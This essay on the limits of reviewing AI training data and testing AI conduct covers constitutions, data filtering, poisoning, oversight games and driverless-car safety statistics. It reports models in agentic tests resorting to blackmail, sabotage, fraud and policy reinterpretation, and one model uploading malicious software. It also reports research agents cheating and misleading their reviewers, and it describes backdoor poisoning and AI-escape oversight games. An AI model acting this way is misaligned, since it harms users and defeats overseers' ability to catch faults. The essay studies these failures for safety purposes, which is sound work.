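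Part of the dispute was about words such as "knowledge". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with a measurement, the complexity of a task, which it defines as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given average score on that task. A program that does school mathematics from scratch would be very long, but one that can call on a pretrained model may be short, and the difference in length is the amount of information the model already contains about the task. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits on the task's complexity.

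A 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt some models to a task with strong results. Programs this short worked best with models that had already been through post-training, while models that had only been pretrained often needed megabytes or gigabytes to do as well. A company could review a gigabyte of plain text, which would take one person about six years to read. But a program can also consist of changes to a model's parameters, which nobody can read as instructions.

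The measurement is a limited guide to whether a program can be trusted, because its score is an average over many inputs. A program that behaved well in all but one case in a million would score almost the same as a perfect one. The experiments covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. They support the claim that a little information can bring out an ability, but provide little evidence about whether it can rule out a rare and destructive act.

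### From written rules to training examples

Companies also condense the conduct they want into public documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The version Anthropic published in January 2026 runs to 84 pages, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports a shift from rigid rules towards principles, although some absolute prohibitions remain, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic stresses in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the document explains the reasons behind its intentions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* calls the text the final authority on how Claude should behave, but says that it does not fully fit some specialized models and that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

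Such a document affects a model only if it changes the training data or the scores. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024, developers show a model the relevant rules and have it reason about them in writing before it answers. They then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the rules. During reinforcement learning, a grader that can see the rules scores further answers. A model trained this way might respond to a request to clear a disk by recalling a rule against irreversible actions and requesting confirmation before deleting anything.

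Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training text and to rank answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such data set, meant to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional tests that tempted it, for instance, to blackmail an engineer or sabotage research. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting very similar temptations. Training on these 30 million tokens reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also gave good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

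Just 3 million tokens of a different kind of data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, produced the same result. Claude drafted each user's request from a section of the constitution and improved the draft, then wrote an answer and revised that answer while referring to the section. The last revision mattered most, as the misconduct rate was 19% without it instead of about 1%.

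One person could read the set's 3 million tokens in about four weeks, so people could review all of it. But in this procedure Claude wrote the requests and answers and did the revising. A developer would still have to decide to have people review the set.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether a model learns more from examples if it is first trained on documents about the rules. Between pretraining and post-training, they trained open Qwen models on 41 million tokens of machine-written documents discussing a set of rules and the reasons for them. They then trained the models on ordinary conversations and tested them as email agents in scenarios that revealed they might be replaced. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. With a comparison method based on the first stage of deliberative alignment, the rates were 48%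 and 14%. With enough examples, however, one model did about as well without the extra documents.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained them, and a third divided them into more detailed rules. With only the rules, one model reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Detailed rules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. This fits GPT-6 Astra's argument to AISI that nothing forbade its attack, since a model that has learned only a list of prohibitions can look for what the list omits.

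### Whether the unread text still matters

In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, no one could have told from reading the examples what a model would learn from them. The examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Two models were trained on the same examples, but one had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first tended to prefer cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

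In that experiment, the researchers knew what both models had been trained on beforehand. Normally, nobody has reviewed most of the text a model is trained on before post-training, and that text may contain many competing explanations for the same good conduct. An assistant that never deletes files without asking might have learned to care about the files' owner, or only to avoid complaints. Those motives would lead to different conduct when nobody is likely to notice a deletion.

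*Alignment Pretraining* measured how discussion of AI in the corpus influences a model. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, on about 550 billion tokens. One model's training data was ordinary text, and another's was text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added machine-written stories, articles and papers about AI systems that faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted. These made up about 1% of the text. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to itself.

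| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the added text | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| AI giving in to temptation added | 51% | 40% |
| AI resisting temptation added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose badly half the time, so the figures of 45% and 51% may partly reflect confusion rather than bad inclinations. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain that way. Adding good examples also worked better than removing bad ones, which suggests that developers can improve a corpus without finding everything wrong with it. Good examples can also be added late, as the finished model chose badly 15.2% of the time when they were added only in the last 1% of training before post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout.

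Post-training reduced these differences without removing them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on extra accounts of misbehaving AI did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training can correct bad conduct more easily once a model has learned to represent it clearly.

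The models were small, the tests were multiple-choice, and the post-training included no reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added reinforcement learning. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models, and trained copies on 230,000 of the same good or bad documents. They then put these copies and an unmodified one through post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, deliberately without safety training.

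The three models still ranked in the expected order on the original multiple-choice questions, but the gaps were smaller than before. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference in their average scores. It suggested that the documents might have made the subject of AI misconduct more prominent, regardless of how the stories ended.

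Kutasov and colleagues report the opposite for Claude. They used documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. The amount of text does not easily explain the disagreement, because OpenAI used 340 million tokens and Anthropic saw an effect with 14 million. The content may matter more, since Anthropic's documents described the character it wanted Claude to have, while OpenAI's were about many fictional systems. Li and colleagues also found that documents and examples of good conduct worked far better together than either alone, and OpenAI's experiment had no such examples. Both companies were testing their own models, and neither result shows what the rest of an unread corpus contributes.

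### Attempts that few people read

Reviewing post-training data is also getting harder because much of it does not exist until training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts for an automated grader to score, and the attempts change as it learns. InstructGPT's third step already worked this way with single answers, but an agent's attempt can include hundreds of commands and their results.

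Suppose a developer trains an agent on 100,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, and attempts average 10,000 tokens. The run produces 16 billion tokens, which would take about 400 person-years to read. If the developer then corrects a faulty grader and repeats the run, reviewers have another 16 billion tokens to read.

Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts when they assessed Claude Opus 5. Suppose a run had a million transcripts and experts read 500 of them at random without finding a fault. By the rule of three, as many as 6,000 of the million could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. The share that people read probably falls as developers do more reinforcement learning, because computers can produce transcripts much faster than a company can hire readers. To confirm this, a developer would have to publish how many transcripts were produced and how many people read for successive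 models.

People can review the tasks and graders instead, since these are much shorter than the attempts. This catches some mistakes, such as a grader that accepts an empty file as a finished report, but reviewers can't easily predict from a task what a model will learn by attempting it. Kutasov and colleagues took training tasks in which users made harmful requests in a chat and added descriptions of tools the model could use. The requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use for them, yet misconduct in tests of agents fell substantially, which surprised the researchers.

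This unread material can also affect a model's conduct more than the documents that people chose. In OpenAI's experiment, further reinforcement learning changed the models' conduct in realistic tests more than the choice between good and bad documents did. Most of the conversation scores improved, even though the tasks had nothing to do with safety. The unread attempts did no obvious harm there, but nobody had selected them for their effect on conduct, and other tasks might make it worse.

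### Where small sets have worked and where they have failed

Small data sets have worked best on behavior that the examples show directly, such as following an instruction, keeping to a format or refusing an openly harmful request. In the experiments on blackmail and sabotage, a few million well-chosen tokens also changed what a model did in a setting that the examples never mentioned. This is evidence for the developer's reply, although the researchers already knew which misconduct they were looking for.

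When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its data on harmless conduct came from conversations without tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but when testers gave the models tools and a goal, some of them resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety data did not cover such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including from science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so part of its good conduct may have been tied to a character it had learned to play.

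Training a model on close copies of a test it failed is a poor remedy. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test. The developer also loses a useful warning, because the model passes the test without having improved much elsewhere.

Explicit prohibitions have failed too. The Harvard Gazette describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malicious software to a real public code library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute rules. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute said at a Harvard event in September 2026 that he could not promise Claude would follow the document every time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026)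 describes four more cases, in which leading models working as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material or coached whistleblowers. Case studies cannot show how common such conduct is, but these came a year after the blackmail tests had shown developers that models that behave well in conversation might not do so as agents.

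## Whether machines can do the reviewing

Software can read text as fast as developers collect it, and it already sorts most training data and grades most of models' attempts. How far people can rely on it depends partly on how intelligent the reviewer has to be. Developers can test a simple program on the one thing it does, but if the reviewer has to understand what people want, they need a second system much like the one they were trying to check.

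### Filtering out a narrow subject

A pretraining filter is a program that decides which documents stay in a corpus. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to keep a model from learning about biological weapons. As a stand-in, they targeted fairly harmless facts on neighbouring subjects, such as how researchers modify viruses. The full filter worked in three steps:

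1. A language model went through 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject and listed their characteristic terms, about 6,000 in all.
2. Software searched every document in the corpus for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, examined the rest. It had learned from about 198,000 examples labelled by experts or by a language model.

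In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, says in its summary, *Deep Ignorance*, that the software went through more than 400 million documents. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

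The filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of the unwanted knowledge, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. After further training on 300 million tokens about the unwanted subject, they still knew much less about it than an unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail after less than a tenth as much training. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it, so an agent that can search the web can get around the filter. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* later warned that filtering alone cannot make a model safe if anyone can download and retrain it.

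Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* when they removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores in harmless subjects did not fall significantly.

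Chen and colleagues also compared reviewers of different ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written definition of harmful content, sorted a set of test documents best, closely followed by a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried the small model both alone and in a two-step filter with Sonnet. The small model worked better alone, reducing the harmful knowledge, while the two-step filter slightly increased it. The researchers suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. They also suggest that labelled examples conveyed what counts as harmful better than a written definition did.

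Filtering whole documents may also be too coarse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English web pages, which a filter for French documents would have left in. They therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as the unwanted subject. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about a 30th. Filtering also became more effective as models grew, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

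Outsiders know little about how companies filter the training data for their own models. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025). OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biological knowledge from the training data for a model it released for download. But O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had explained exactly what it removed or how it measured success.

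### What a 99% filter leaves behind

Suppose a corpus has 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are bad, and a filter catches 99% of the bad ones but also flags 1% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad documents | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| Good documents | about 100 million | about 9.9 billion |

Only about one flagged document in a thousand is bad. Reading every flagged document, at four and a half minutes each, would take about 3,750 person-years. The developer could discard them all and remove only 1% of the corpus, but nobody would know what harmless text had gone with the bad. Filtering C4 this way removed a disproportionate amount of text about gay and transgender people.

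The 1,000 bad documents that pass are harder to deal with. They may do little harm if they contain scattered facts, but in a poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model. To have a 95% chance of finding even one bad document among the 9.9 billion that pass, people would have to read about 30 million at random, which would take 1,100 person-years.

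A second filter with the same error rates could cut the flagged pile to about 1.1 million documents, provided its mistakes are independent of the first filter's. A team of 41 people could read those in a year, but the second filter would release another 990 bad documents. If the developer ran it on the passed documents instead, it would reduce the number of missed bad documents from 1,000 to 10 but flag another 99 million good ones. The filters' mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because two classifiers that learned from similar examples will tend to miss the same unusual documents.

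It is also hard to establish that a filter catches 99% of bad documents. To measure this, developers need a collection of bad documents that they found without the filter's help. If one document in 100,000 is bad, people would have to read about 10 million random documents to collect a hundred bad ones, which would take 375 person-years. Chen and colleagues instead had a model write harmful documents, which made the test possible but probably misleading. They also read samples of what their filter had flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. This checks for false alarms but not for misses, which are among the documents the filter didn't flag.

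### From an answer back to its sources

Developers can also start from a model's output and search the training data for text it may have come from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's open models. It compares an answer with 3.2 billion training documents and shows the longest and most unusual exact matches, in about four and a half seconds on average. It is fast because its developers sorted the corpus in advance by every possible starting point, as a dictionary sorts words, so the software can look up a phrase without scanning all the text.

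If a model's answer includes the claim that a certain command moves files to the trash, a user could find web pages with the same wording and check whether they are reliable. But Liu and colleagues caution against assuming that a matching page caused the answer. The model might have given the same answer without that page, or learned it from pages that express the idea in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) also reports that the tool often failed to rank the true source of longer code passages first after someone had renamed the variables.

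Influence functions address causes more directly. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if its developers added a given document to the training data or removed it. Let f be the behaviour of interest, such as the probability that a model deletes a folder without asking. If a document z receives a small extra weight ε in training, f changes by approximately

−ε ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here L(z) is the model's error on the document, ∇ is the slope with respect to the model's parameters, and H measures how the slope of the total training error changes as the parameters move. In a model with one parameter, if ∇f is 10, ∇L(z) is −2 and H is 4, an extra weight of 0.01 raises the probability of deletion by 0.01 × 10 × 2 / 4 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

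For a model with 52 billion parameters, H has 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, too many to calculate in full. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation to study models of that size. They found that a document's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases came in the opposite order from the text under study.

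Later tests were less encouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that the method did poorly in most settings, partly because of approximation errors. A more fundamental problem, they argued, is that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), the highest-scoring documents are relevant on average but do not always contain the property researchers are trying to explain.

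Both kinds of tool start from a model's answer or action. They can help explain why a model misbehaved once somebody has noticed, but they can't trace a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

### Machines that supervise conduct

Developers also use models to review the output of models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using principles that people wrote, and developers train it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and developers train a reward model on its choices instead of human ratings of harmlessness.

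Also in 2022, researchers at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, which helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 the company applied the idea to computer code. Its critic model caught many bugs that human reviewers overlooked, but sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

In a third line of work, weak-to-strong generalization, researchers test whether a strong model can learn from a less capable supervisor. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, including the incorrect labels. The strong models often outperformed their supervisors, apparently because they already had a better grasp of the task and did not copy every error. The improvement was much smaller for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to judging what people want.

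Scalable oversight means supervising work that people cannot fully check themselves, usually with help from other AI systems. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well it works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent, and rated the models with the Elo system from chess. An overseer rated E_G beats an opponent rated E_H with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)), which gives 50% for equal ratings and about 9% for an overseer 400 points behind.

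A model's rating in a game can rise faster or more slowly than its general ability, so the researchers fitted a line relating the two for each role in each game. They used these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
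| Mafia | Find the hidden culprit among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half the debates, so even the best result is close to chance. These estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so three steps at 90% each would give an overall success rate of 0.9³, or about 73%. The researchers told the opponents to deceive, used simplified games and tested models that are now old, so the percentages are a poor forecast for any real system. But the results suggest that the kind of task matters a great deal. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In the code game, general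 ability helped the attackers more than the overseers.

By 2026, models were also doing research on how to supervise and correct other models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score from several public tests. For all ten faults, the top-scoring methods also helped on a test that the agents had never seen. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

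The comparison with people was uneven. The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose ideas but could not revise them after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The winning data set had about 2,400 examples, which one person could read in a 40-hour week at a minute each.

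All of this required a test for each fault. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper, states that limit in its title. It also notes that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Who checks the checker

If a model reviews the data or the conduct of another model, its reviews need checking too. A third model could check them, but its work would also need checking. The automated-research experiment had several such layers. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, and another instance of it approved the code. After each run, a monitor searched the agents' records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever the monitor flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then ran and scored the audits. People designed the arrangement and approved each public test after inspecting about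 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers.

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by luck, but eight had tried to mislead the model that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The monitoring may have missed other cases, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

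*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that such a chain could approve a dangerous system even if no model in it intends any harm. Developers train research agents partly on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers don't notice. Models that share training data and methods will also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only one fault in 100,000 gets past all five. But if none of them can recognize 5% of faults, at least one in 20 gets through, and adding a sixth reviewer of the same kind changes little.

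Bowkis and colleagues doubt that later experiments will expose earlier mistakes in advanced AI as they do in most sciences, because a company might discover that its safety assessment was wrong only after releasing the system. They are concerned with AI far more capable than people. For an assistant that organizes files, developers can still learn from users' reports.

Reviews have already missed serious faults. Anthropic says its auditing before release did not reveal that Claude Mythos 5 was capable of misconduct as severe as the model's attack on a real software project. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes a study in which auditors caught obvious sabotage by models. Automated auditors working alone missed subtle sabotage, so people still had to read the transcripts.

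The chain can stop at anything a person can check without relying on another model. A language model produced the 6,000 terms in O'Brien's word search, but a biologist could read the list in a day and remove the mistakes, which she could not do with the classifier's parameters.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

A common reply to the regress is that checking work takes less ability than doing it. Someone who cannot solve a sudoku can confirm a finished one in a minute. If this holds generally, a reviewer of modest ability can supervise a much more capable system, and people can supervise the reviewer.

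Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, which do not. The reply works well for crisp tasks such as mathematical proofs. It also works for some fuzzy tasks, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, which people can do easily even if they cannot define a bus. It fails where human judgement is unreliable, as when researchers must decide whether a set of experiments shows that a model will behave well in untested situations.

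Engels and colleagues' code game gives the reply some support. An attacker had to write a program that worked normally, contained a hidden fault and looked innocent, while the overseer only had to notice something suspicious. Even the strongest attackers won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers. More capable attackers won more often because more of their faulty programs worked, not because they hid the faults better. These results are hard to reconcile with the estimate that overseers succeed 10% of the time, which comes from the fitted lines and not from a count of games. But the programs were short, and the faults were often obvious to people.

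A chemist who is handed instructions for making a nerve agent can quickly confirm what they are. But to confirm that none of 10 billion documents contains such instructions, a person or machine has to examine them all, because no single page can prove their absence. The same is true of conduct, since tidying one desktop safely is little evidence that the next will be tidied safely.

### How intelligent the reviewer must be

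A word list and a small classifier worked well for filtering out virology because the subject has its own vocabulary and relatively few documents teach it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as cruelty or a willingness to help with crimes. They cite other studies in which models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to provoke, even after safety training. A model can pick up a tendency from many ordinary documents, and it may need to have seen some bad conduct to recognize and refuse it.

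Filtering out a narrow subject can sometimes change a model's tendencies. In *Alignment Pretraining*, small models made fewer bad choices after the researchers removed most discussion of AI. But the researchers had to guess which subject mattered, and a more intelligent filter would not necessarily have improved the guess, because a document's effect depends on what the model learns from it as well as on its content. In the extreme case of subliminal learning, the lists of numbers contained nothing a filter could recognize.

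Whether an action respects what people want is harder to judge than whether a page is about virology. Deleting a folder may be what one user asked for and a disaster for another, even though the command is the same. A reviewer, like Drexler's approval models, therefore needs much of the knowledge the agent needed. For this kind of review, a simple classifier can catch only cases that someone has described in advance, such as permanent deletion.

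However, a reviewer with broad knowledge does not need broad powers. Developers can limit it to approving an action, blocking it or referring it to a person, and people may be able to handle the referrals. If customers give an agent ten million tasks a day and the reviewer refers one in a thousand, people have 10,000 cases to decide. At a minute each, that is a day's work for about 21 people. They would never see the cases in which the reviewer was confident but wrong, and such cases are more likely if the reviewer and the agent learned from the same unread text.

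## What testing behaviour can establish

A developer could watch what the agent does instead of having programs review its training data. People judge guide dogs and new employees by their behaviour, and firms generally hire accountants without asking for a list of everything they have read.

Observers can learn a lot about a person or a dog in a few months because they already know what people and dogs are like. An accountant who has kept honest and accurate books since January is unlikely to forget basic bookkeeping by June. A language model can do a hard job well and then fail at an easier one that looks much the same, so its developer needs far more evidence than the accountant's employer does.

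### Three million clean trials

The rule of three applies to trials as well as to documents, so a developer needs about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total.

If an agent takes five minutes to tidy a test desktop, 1,000 copies working in parallel would finish three million desktops in about ten days. Checking the results takes longer, because software cannot judge whether the owner would be satisfied. One person working full time and spending a minute on each desktop would need 25 years.

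An agent that fails once in a million uses will fail about once a day if people use it a million times a day. That may be acceptable if the failure is a misfiled invoice, but not if it is an emptied bank account. The developer would need about 1.1 billion trials without a failure to show that the agent would fail less than once a year at that level of use.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer makes three million trials by varying each of 3,000 desktops in 1,000 small ways. If failures depend mostly on the desktop, this is closer to running 3,000 independent trials, which can only rule out failure rates above one in 1,000. Or suppose the trials leave out computers shared by a family, which account for 1% of use, and the agent fails half the time on them. The agent could then pass all three million trials and still fail 5,000 times a day.

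### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars are a good case for testing because driving is a single task, miles measure how much of it a car has done, and police and insurers record many of the failures. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a fatal crash, the chance of driving n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. To reach confidence C, testers therefore need

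n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a death. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Matching that rate with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars killed people at about the same rate as human drivers, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. The same 100 cars would take about 400 years to drive that far. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could establish an acceptable injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show in advance that the cars were safe. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it might be impossible to measure their safety accurately until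 large numbers of them were on the road.

Companies put the cars on the road first. Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless service, reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly RAND's minimum, but Waymo says it is still too few miles to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths.

The record is much clearer for more common outcomes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. The latest peer-reviewed study on Waymo's list, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected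 serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate.

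This comparison took a lot of work, even for a single task with an obvious measure of failure. Companies report scrapes that no human driver would mention, so IIHS researchers had to judge from each report whether a person would have called the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates.

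Waymo combines results from successive versions of its software because separating them would leave too few miles for each version. The total shows that the company has run a safe service so far, but it is weaker evidence that next month's software will be safe. The problem is worse for language models, which companies may replace within months.

### What the crash rate left out

Waymo issued several recalls while compiling this record. In December 2025 it recalled about 3,000 cars after some had passed school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The following spring it recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down for a flooded road without stopping (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). In June it recalled 3,871 after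 its cars had driven onto closed freeways at least 13 times (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*). Two more recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Some of the repairs did not work. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are examining many school-bus violations, most of which happened after Waymo said it had put the fix in place. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 and started again in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Three of its cars later entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, California, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The state barred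 Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard".

A car can have these faults and still have an excellent crash rate, because a car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points out that the IIHS comparison doesn't count such violations or cars that block emergency vehicles. In every recall apart from the flooding, somebody had temporarily changed what drivers were allowed to do, with a stop arm, a row of cones or a raised hand. Such signals show what people want at that moment and can override the usual rules of the road.

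Waymo's safety figures also apply only where its cars have driven. They cover surface streets, not freeways, in five urban areas without much snow. Remote staff can give a car extra information when it meets something unusual.

The limited operating area makes the evidence easier to interpret and act on. Waymo could compare its cars with people driving in the same places. On the day a car entered the flooded road, the company tightened its restrictions on weather and location before it had a permanent repair. California could ban the cars from freeways while they continued to serve surface streets, as Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports. This narrowness let people withdraw the cars from the places where they had failed, though it did not protect the cars from surprises.

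### An assistant with no operating area

A general assistant has no such map. Suppose a developer sorts its work into 1,000 kinds of task, 100 kinds of material, 100 sets of tools and permissions, and 10 kinds of other people with a stake in the result. That makes 100 million combinations, and three million trials could cover at most 3% of them. The developer does not have to test them all, because a model that behaves well in one combination will usually behave well in many similar ones. But nobody knows in advance which differences matter. Nick Davidov's loss apparently involved an ordinary request, irreplaceable files, a mistake about which folder was empty and a command that bypassed the trash. A tester might well have tried each of these separately but not all together.

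There is also no good human benchmark, because nobody records how often office assistants throw away the wrong box. Many failures go unnoticed, such as when an assistant leaves an awkward figure out of a report.

Developers partly make up for this by hiring people to provoke failures, a practice called red teaming. Red teams usually find faults much faster than random trials do, but developers can't estimate a failure rate from a red team's search that finds nothing. A developer could also copy Waymo's limited operating area by restricting an agent to certain folders and reversible commands, then extending its permissions as its record grows. The record would be good evidence of how the agent behaves under its current permissions, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave under the next set.

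### When a model recognizes the test

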